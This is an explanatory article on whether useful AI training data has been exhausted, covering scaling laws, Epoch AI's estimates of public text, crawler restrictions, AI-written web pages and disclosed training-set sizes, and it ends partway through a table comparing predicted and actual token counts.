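# Has most useful AI training data already been collected, and which domains remain unsampled?

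## What the question asks

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them mostly on text people have written, including web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. For years, each generation of models was trained on far more text than the last. Since about 2024, some prominent figures in the field have said that the supply is running out. Others answer that models have been trained on only a small fraction of the world's recorded data, and that vastly more exists in hospitals, companies and sensor recordings. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides count different kinds of data.

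### How a model learns from text

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare ones break into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four. An English token averages about 0.8 words, according to a rule of thumb in a December 2024 Nature feature, though OpenAI advises its customers to assume 0.75. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a person would need 170,000 years to read ten trillion tokens, and developers have since exceeded that amount.

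Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it and almost any writing can be used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards pretraining as the source of the intelligence in modern AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes the many other techniques as mostly ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

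Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's overall loss is the average over every token in a test text it has not seen, which researchers also report as log-perplexity.

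In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs and receives a reward when the result is good, which makes similar behaviour more likely. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to check the answers, whereas pretraining needs an enormous quantity of existing text. The warnings about running out of data mainly concern pretraining.

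### Why developers wanted ever more data

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models, data or computing power grow. The one that did most to raise the demand for text comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a team at the AI lab DeepMind. They asked how a developer with a fixed budget of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP) should divide it between a bigger model and more text. To find out they trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. One of their three methods was to fit the final loss to this expression:

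$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because writing is never perfectly predictable. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited data. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

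Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and training text should grow equally, each roughly with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute calls for a little over three times as much of both. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's existing model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

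The original formula was fitted incorrectly because the fitting software stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original figures and found that the published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The paper's own fit gives around 20, in line with the other two methods, so the practical rule does not change.

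With their numbers, one can also check by hand that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. In the corrected formula, Gopher's penalty is 0.05 for limited size and 0.13 for limited data. Chinchilla's penalties are both about 0.08, which gives a smaller total.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs 20N training tokens and about 120N² floating-point operations. Model size and data therefore both rise with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion would need 216.2 trillion. The larger figure is about 70% of the roughly 300 trillion tokens that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates as the effective stock of public text.

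Developers often go well beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that were still improving at up to 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model.

The returns to more data do shrink. With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent, doubling the data cuts the data penalty by about 22%, and halving the penalty takes six to seven times as much text. The formula also treats D as a count of tokens from one mixture of sources, so it has no term for the difference between another trillion tokens of web pages and a trillion tokens of something no model has trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the data was of high quality.

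### Peak data, or almost none of it

The best-known claim that AI training data has run out came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet", as Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and concluded that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) also quotes him as saying "we have achieved peak data and there'll be no more".

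The fossil-fuel comparison is loose because training on a text does not use it up. On the most sensible reading, Sutskever meant that text with something new in it is running out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*, he pointed to AI agents, synthetic data (data that a model or simulator generates), and letting models compute for longer before they answer as ways forward, so he was not predicting that AI would stop improving. He held to the main point a year later, in a November 2025 interview that The Decoder summarised, where he described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an "age of research".

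Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, went further. In an interview streamed on X in January 2025, he said that AI training had used up the sum of human knowledge and that this had happened "basically last year" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training exhausted in 2024* (2025) quotes him listing "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos".

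The part about books is hard to believe if taken literally. Only weeks before, Harvard had announced a plan to make public-domain material more widely available for AI, including the text of nearly one million scanned books, according to Harvard Law School's *Harvard's Library Innovation Lab launches initiative to use public domain data*. That plan would have little point if every developer already had every book. The word "interesting" also narrows Musk's claim from all video to the video worth having.

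Andrew Trask and Lacey Strahm answer both men by name in the Institute for Progress's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025). The largest training set whose size they could find is about 180 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen consumer hard drives. They estimate that the world has digitised about 180 zettabytes of data, or 180 billion terabytes. They call this "an access problem rather than a scarcity problem", and the data they have in mind includes health records, financial transactions and industrial sensor readings.

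OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy-protecting networks for non-public data, makes the same argument in *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, estimating that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data. Its view is not independent of the Trask and Strahm essay, which it presents as its own publication in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control*. OpenMined's mission also depends on private data being worth unlocking.

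The two claims are about largely different data. Sutskever is talking about the internet as a source of pretraining data, which in practice means public text, and researchers measure that in tokens. Trask and Strahm count the bytes in every kind of file, whoever holds it. Text converts easily between the two units (Trask and Strahm assume six terabytes per trillion tokens), but nobody has a comparable conversion rate for a bank's ledger or a year of turbine readings.

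The two sides can accept each other's facts and still disagree about whether closed data would improve models anywhere near as much as the web did. Sutskever never claimed that hospitals had released their records, and OpenMined grants that no other public body of data is as rich as the web and that "the low-hanging fruit has been eaten". Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, has said that people who worry about running out of data take too narrow a view of what counts as data, given the untapped information in health care, education and the environment. Pablo Villalobos, who led Epoch AI's study of the stock of text, told Nature that some learning seems to carry over between types of data, but that he was "not very hopeful about that approach".

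### Four states of data

It is easier to see what each side has in view after sorting data by what stands between it and a model.

Some data is **already used**. Developers have trained on Wikipedia for years, for example, so training a new model on one of its articles only reuses that data. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a more obscure page has been used. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports in its 2026 AI Index that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets behind several of their most resource-intensive models, let alone the contents.

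Other data is **open but unused**, such as a public-domain library book that no one has scanned. Anyone may legally copy it, and the only obstacles are cost and effort.

A hospital record is **recorded but closed**. It exists, probably in digital form, but privacy law, professional duty and the hospital's own interests keep it from outsiders. Data can be closed to some developers and open to others. Meta trains its AI on audio and images that its Quest headsets collect, according to Nature, but rival developers don't have access to that data.

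Other data has **never been recorded**. After an operation, a surgeon writes up what she found and did, but there is usually no record of how her hands moved, how hard her fingers pressed or what small corrections she made. Nobody can license or buy a record that doesn't exist, so someone would have to capture the next operation with sensors or cameras.

Data can become more or less available for training. A scanning project makes books available, while a publisher that blocks crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, closes off pages that used to be open. Sutskever and Musk are in effect saying that little valuable data remains open and unused. The 180 zettabytes, by contrast, are overwhelmingly recorded but closed. That total covers only digitised data, so it also leaves out the surgeon's hand movements.

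### Three readings of the question

The claim that "most useful training data has already been collected" is ambiguous, partly because of the word "collected." A hospital, for example, has collected its own records, but what matters for AI is whether developers have collected them for training. Even with "collected" defined that way, the claim has several meanings.

The question could be about whether training sets contain most of the world's data, measured in bytes. This version is the easiest to check and probably the least informative. A security camera recording an empty corridor for a year produces more bytes than all the text in the English Wikipedia, but few people would expect a language model to learn more from the footage.

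A more demanding version of the question is whether developers already have most of the data that would improve *today's* models at what they already do. The test is whether adding new data lowers the loss, or raises scores on existing tasks, by more than the same amount of familiar text would. Volume is a poor guide, because the thousandth report of the same football match adds very little to the first few, while a modest archive on a subject the web covers badly might add a lot. The scaling laws above measure data only by token count, so they can't be used to answer this question. Answering it requires training models with and without the new data and comparing them.

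The claim could also be about abilities that models still lack. A model might predict every public text on surgery very well and still have no usable sense of how hard to pull a suture. This gap would barely affect its loss on text, since surgeons seldom write that knowledge down. In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue argues that the next dataset becomes more valuable as models get more capable, because automating a whole job means covering all of its tasks, including the obscure ones. This is a commentator's argument rather than a measurement, but it shows why someone could accept everything Sutskever said about the internet and still think that most data collection is yet to come.

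Reinforcement learning complicates this last version. If developers can build a practice task and check the results, a model may learn a skill even when no record of it exists, so missing data does not always mean a lasting gap in ability.

These versions of the question may well have different answers. A developer could hold a billionth of the world's bytes and still have most of the writing that would improve a chatbot, but have almost no data that would help a robot in an operating theatre. The closed records could also mostly repeat what textbooks teach, in which case even a vast archive would add little.

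## How much public text exists, and when models would use it all

Nobody can count the words on the public web directly, so researchers estimate the total by sampling and multiplying. The best-known attempt is *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 Epoch AI paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, who rewrote it in 2024. They estimated how much public text exists and how much the largest models train on, then projected both figures forward to find the year in which a single training run would need the whole supply.

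### Counting the web's text

The indexed web is the part of the web that search engines list. The paper's formula for its stock of text in year y is

$$S(y) = N \times B \times T \times (1+g)^{\,y-y_0}$$

where N is the number of pages, B the average bytes of plain text on a page, T the number of tokens per byte, and g the yearly growth since the base year.

The number of pages is the hardest figure to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, some common and some rare, measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web documents, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears in one document in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, Google's index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. Google's own counts are also inconsistent, since the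 programming interface that the researchers queried reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page.

For the length of a page they used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets. Its average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. So the stock is

$$\frac{250 \text{ billion} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

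The paper's own median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range. The simulated median probably exceeds the simple product because the ranges are lopsided. For example, the page count could be nearly five times higher than 250 billion but only two and a half times lower.

The same arithmetic gives the paper's figure of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, whose archive had about 75 billion distinct addresses. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more each month, but many of these are repeat captures of the same pages, which add nothing to the stock of text.

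For the whole web, including what people post behind a login, Villalobos and colleagues started from people instead of pages. Using the user statistics of large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then assumed that the average internet user writes the same amount every year, so that output in any earlier year depends only on how many users there were:

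$$S(y) = D_{2024}\int_{1950}^{y}\frac{U(x)}{U(2024)}\,dx$$

Here D is the text uploaded in 2024 and U(x) is the number of internet users in year x, which is the world's population times the share of it online. Most users came online recently, so the integral equals only about eleven years of writing at the 2024 rate. At 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year, that is roughly 2,000 to 5,500 trillion tokens, close to the paper's interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion, which has a median of 3,100 trillion.

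That total is best read as a rough upper limit on public text. The researchers estimated the text that search engines cannot reach by scaling up from single platforms, and got 140 trillion tokens using Reddit's figures but 3,000 trillion using Facebook's.

### From raw text to effective stock

Much of the indexed web is duplicated, garbled or nearly empty. Villalobos and colleagues judged from other groups' filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. Training on the same text a second or third time still improves a model, though less each time, so they counted repetition as multiplying the supply by up to five.

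Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion. If training on them repeatedly is as useful as having three or four times as many, the effective stock is 300 to 400 trillion. In their summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

On these numbers, the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens includes only about 100 trillion distinct tokens worth using. The rest comes from training on the same text more than once.

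### When demand meets supply

Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to the training set sizes of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens.

A trend like that could slow if power, chips or money ran short, so they made another projection from training compute. At Hoffmann and colleagues' 20 tokens per parameter, training on D tokens takes C = 6D²/20 operations, so

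$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,C}{6}}$$

Compute-optimal training with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 410 trillion tokens, roughly the effective stock of public text. The researchers expected developers to reach that much compute in 2028, and gave the two projections equal weight in the final forecast.

If a training set of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, when it would pass the estimated stock of public text. The paper's median year for full use is also 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

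Demand for training data grows exponentially, so the date when models would use all public text depends only weakly on how much text there is. Doubling the stock delays that date by less than ten months, and a tenfold error in estimating the stock moves it by about two years and seven months. A vague estimate of the web's size can therefore still give a fairly narrow range of dates.

"Full use" here means one training run would need all the effective stock. Models could still improve after that point, because developers could make them bigger even if data stayed fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could yield as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute normally would, though at a higher cost, before gains level off.

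### Why overtraining brings the date forward

Developers overtrain a model when they use more than 20 training tokens per parameter, so overtraining by a factor of five means using 100 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, this makes the training set about 2.2 times as large (the square root of five), which equals nearly a year of growth at the historical rate. Models would then use the full stock of public text in 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much data and would have used up the stock in 2025, according to Villalobos and colleagues.

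Meta has overtrained models at both levels, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold and the 8-billion version nearly a hundredfold. The largest models tend to be trained on closer to 20 tokens per parameter, because overtraining them costs so much.

To estimate how much developers might overtrain, the researchers modelled a company that splits its computing budget between training a model and running it for customers, who use it more if it is better or cheaper. Depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price, the most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to about a hundredfold. The researchers took fivefold as a reasonable guess, but their analysis gives no specific reason to choose that value over others in the range.

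### How well the premises hold

In the forecast, the stock grows by 0 to 10% a year. That range is partly a compromise, because an earlier study tracked Google's index for nine years and found that it rose and fell without lasting growth. This is odd, since the numbers of internet users and Wikipedia articles each grow by about 2% a year. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead pages may cancel out new ones, as 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also cap its index and drop the pages it values least. In that case the index would undercount the web, but the missing pages would mostly be ones that developers filter out anyway.

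Estimates of the stock of public text could be too low if Google and Common Crawl miss growth outside the West. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, whereas one observatory of online languages estimates that English makes up about 20% of web content. Correcting for that difference could make the estimated stock up to 2.25 times larger. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock that size would last eleven months longer.

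A more serious weakness is that the forecast, like the scaling laws, counts every token that passes the filter equally, so it estimates when the total will run out but not when any particular subject will. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) sorted the million most-visited websites by content and found that shopping was the largest category, at 18.6%. A developer could run out of good writing about surgery and still have trillions of tokens of product descriptions left.

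Outsiders also can't observe how much training data the largest AI companies use. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the size of the training sets behind GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues left both models out of the historical trend. They inferred about 13 trillion tokens for each from an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. If the companies had overtrained fivefold, the true figure would be about 29 trillion. Companies now disclose this information even less often, so one could pass the supposed limit without outsiders noticing.

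### How the forecast has moved

The original 2022 paper predicted that models would use all high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that high-quality data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments by other groups showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can usefully train on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Together these changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, not far from the current figure.

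The date moved back four years because the researchers changed their view of which text was usable, not because anyone found new text. Their view could change again.

Epoch AI's more recent page on dataset trends says that language training sets are growing 3.7-fold a year, well above the 2.4-fold in the paper. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, training sets growing at that rate would pass 300 trillion in late 2026 or early 2027. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, likewise says that public text could plausibly run out before 2027, but that data overall is unlikely to run out by 2030 because developers can turn to synthetic data and to images and other media.

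Estimating from compute gives a later date. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and compute has grown about fivefold a year. A run large enough to need the whole stock would use a hundred times as much compute, and growth at that pace would take just under three years to reach it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so this again suggests 2028.

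Compute can grow fivefold a year and training data 3.7-fold only if developers overtrain more every year. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, fivefold growth in compute calls for 2.2 times the data. Sustaining 3.7 would mean nearly tripling the tokens per parameter each year, which seems unlikely to last, so 2028 looks like the safer central estimate for when models that are not heavily overtrained would use all public text. Reinforcement learning could push that date slightly later. Epoch AI cites reports that the later stages of training may soon take as much compute as pretraining, and if half the compute goes to stages that need little web text, full use would come about five months later.

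### Text that developers may no longer collect

These estimates count all public text as available, including pages that websites ask crawlers not to collect. A site makes this request in a file called robots.txt, and compliance is voluntary. Sites gained an easy way to refuse AI training in August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect the file.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used open training sets. The study came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, and used archived copies of the sites to trace their rules for crawlers from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a domain's tokens as restricted if the domain fully barred at least one crawler on a list of those run by AI companies and web archives. The restricted share of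 all tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. For the domains that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

Those shares overstate the loss to most individual developers, because a site counted as restricted if it barred even one crawler. In the largest domains of C4, one of the three training sets, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI, but sites holding only 9.8% barred Google's AI crawler. However, terms of service restricted the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens. Most crawlers ignore such terms, although a site's owner might be able to enforce them in court.

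Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, 10.6% of the million most-visited sites fully blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Among news outlets, the share was 34.2%. It was 55.4% for outlets that a media-rating organisation scored high on factual reporting and 3.7% for those it scored low. These are shares of sites, not tokens, so they can't extend Longpre and colleagues' series, but they also show restrictions concentrated among large and well-regarded sources.

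The 2026 figures are patchier, and two of the surveys come from companies that sell web-scraping services. In July, HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* found that 15% of 10,894 domains blocked at least one AI crawler, and Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* found that 12.7% of sites did so by name. Zyte also reports that another 27.2% block all bots, but this is hard to reconcile with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that only 4% of popular sites block Google's search crawler. Blocking seems rare among small firms, since *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that only 18 of 569 startup websites, or 3.2%, blocked any training crawler.

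Files like these may also understate the barriers, because some sites now block crawlers at the network level. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, which blocks AI training crawlers by default on new domains. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google can still reach about twice as much content as other leading AI companies, because it uses a single crawler for search and AI and few sites want to disappear from search results. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in this account.

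It is unclear how far crawlers obey robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected the rules. PPC Land's *Czech publishers get new robots.txt shield against AI scrapers* reports that one of those studies also found that compliance falls as the rules get stricter and that some AI crawlers rarely check the file. Reddit has sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic accessed the site more than 100,000 times after saying it had stopped.

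Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove copies that already exist. FineWeb-Edu is an open training set of educational pages taken from Common Crawl. Over 20% of the tokens it gathered before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the educational quality of newly crawled text. The share that passed FineWeb-Edu's quality threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But they found that highly factual news outlets' share of tokens in a related training set fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025.

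In Epoch's model, losing 7% of the stock brings full use forward by only a month, and losing a third brings it forward by five to six months. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes an AI vendor at the 2024 workshop on crawler controls who was similarly unconcerned, saying that "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opt out. That is fair as a remark about volume, but less reassuring for recent journalism, because the restrictions are concentrated there and old copies can't replace new articles.

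### Pages written by AI

The web also contains more and more text written by models. Villalobos and colleagues set out to measure the stock of human-written text, so model-written pages raise any count of web pages without adding to that stock.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) published the most thorough measurement of AI-generated text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so they estimated its error rates from texts of known origin and from pages captured before 2022, when almost nobody used language models to write. After correcting for those errors, they found that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by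 8.1 points a year after that.

About four-fifths of the increase came from sites that few other sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected sites, 11.6% on the most-connected, and about 6% on US government and university domains.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found much less AI-written text. In a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues put the figure for English-only pages at 32.8%. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector. Pew reported what the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for AI text that the software missed. That probably explains part of the gap, but a threefold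 difference is too large to treat either number as settled.

The share is higher among new pages. Pew found signs of AI in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The firm Graphite analysed 55,400 English-language articles and listicles and found that AI produced 48% of new ones within two years of that release and around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). These shares are far below the 90% of online content that a 2022 Europol report estimated AI would generate by 2026.

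If developers discarded every page that contains AI text, Epoch's date would come less than four months earlier, based on Visokay and colleagues' higher estimate. Developers also still have crawls from before AI writing was common. AI writing has a larger effect on future supply. If models write about half of new articles, human writing is growing more slowly than the web, and the upper end of Epoch's range for growth, 10% a year, is probably too high.

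## How much web text models have already been trained on

The largest disclosed training sets contain about 33 to 36 trillion tokens. That is a few per cent of the raw text on the indexed web, but about a third of the text worth training on. Both shares are rough, partly because a disclosed total can include repeated text, model-generated text, and material from outside the web.

### The disclosed sizes

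Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 that September. In April 2025, Meta reported more than 30 trillion for Llama 4 Behemoth, including images and video, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Nearly all the later figures come from developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). It then trained that model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media to make K2.5, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. DeepSeek came close to Qwen3's total, training the smaller of its two V4 models, Flash, on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, Pro, on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

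Disclosed text training sets grew 2.4-fold in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen3, in line with the trend behind Epoch AI's forecast. That trend implies a set of 58 trillion tokens in 2026, but DeepSeek-V4, about a year after Qwen3, was trained on slightly less text than Qwen3. If the disclosed sets are representative, models will reach the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens later than 2028. Closed developers may be training on much more text than open ones.

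Token totals from different developers are only roughly comparable, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. The Korean model Motif 3, for example, has a vocabulary in which one token can cover several words. Its developer counts 12.5 trillion training tokens, but estimates in *Motif 3* (2026) that other developers' tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

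### Repeated text and synthetic text

Villalobos and colleagues distinguish the size of a dataset from the number of tokens a model sees in training, which is larger if the model sees some of the data more than once. Most developers publish a single total without saying which of the two it is. DeepSeek, for example, doesn't say how many of its 33 trillion tokens are repeats.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained on 26.7 trillion tokens. For the main stage of training, the team gathered 16.35 trillion tokens, expanded them to about 23 trillion by repeating favoured sources, and trained on about 20 trillion of those. They used the best web pages and the synthetic text two to six times each and left out pages of middling quality. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports training two models on four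 passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens.

Synthetic text makes up a large part of some recent training sets. The K2 Team, at a university in Abu Dhabi, published its training data along with six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Four of the models trained on 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of those are synthetic, so people wrote at most 12 trillion. Some of the synthetic text is new writing, such as the 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions that the team had two existing models write for 250 million mathematics problems.

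Other synthetic text rephrases existing writing. The American company Arcee AI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity Large model, and about 6.5 trillion of them were rephrased web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA produced 2.1 trillion new tokens for its own model by applying five rewriting prompts to fairly good pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between 2013 and 2025. A page and its five rewrites count as six pages' worth of tokens, even though the author's knowledge in them comes from a single page.

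The K2 Team also added tokens without using a model. It appended questions, such as how often the letter "g" occurs in the text, to its best web pages and had a program work out the answers. The team acknowledges that these questions and answers add no information that was not already in the page.

| Date | Model | Tokens in training | What the total includes | Disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
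| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | No split given here | Meta |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | No split given here | Alibaba |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Over 30 trillion | Text, images and video | Meta |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | About 36 trillion | No split given here | Alibaba |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | No split given here | *Kimi K2* |
| February 2026 | Trinity Large | 17 trillion | Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
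| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | No split between human and synthetic text | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| July 2026 | Soofi S | 26.7 trillion | 16.35 trillion before repetition in the main stage | Droste and colleagues |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon (four of six models) | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion synthetic | *K2-Horizon* |

It is unclear whether the amount of human writing in these sets, excluding repeats and synthetic text, has grown much since 2024. K2-Horizon's 12 trillion tokens of human text are fewer than Llama 3's total of 15 trillion, which Meta assembled before developers made synthetic text on this scale. DeepSeek may well have used more human text than either, but it has not published the figures needed to confirm this.

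One also cannot add the developers' totals together. About 70% of Motif 3's data comes from NVIDIA's open Nemotron collections, which also supplied most of the web text for Soofi S and the text for the Loopie models. NVIDIA built its web collections from Common Crawl, so adding these models' totals would count the same pages several times.

### Estimating what closed models used

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish such totals for many of their largest models. Outsiders usually estimate the totals for closed models from training compute. Even open releases can leave out information about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for.

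For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 5 \times 10^{25}}{6}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13}$$

or about 13 trillion tokens, for a model with some 650 billion parameters.

The compute figure is often an estimate too. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models, marks which figures the developer reported and which Epoch AI estimated. Errors in the compute figure have a limited effect on the number of tokens, which scales with the square root of compute. If the true compute were double the estimate, the number of tokens would be only 41% higher.

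Assuming 20 tokens per parameter can cause much larger errors. An overtrained model has seen many more tokens than that, so the rule overestimates its size and underestimates its training data. The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters because they route each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only the 49 billion it uses for any given token count towards the compute.

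Applying the rule to models whose training sets are known shows how large the error can be:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Tokens the rule predicts | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 8 billion | 7 × 10²³ | 1.5 trillion | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 trillion | 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 trillion | 33 trillion |

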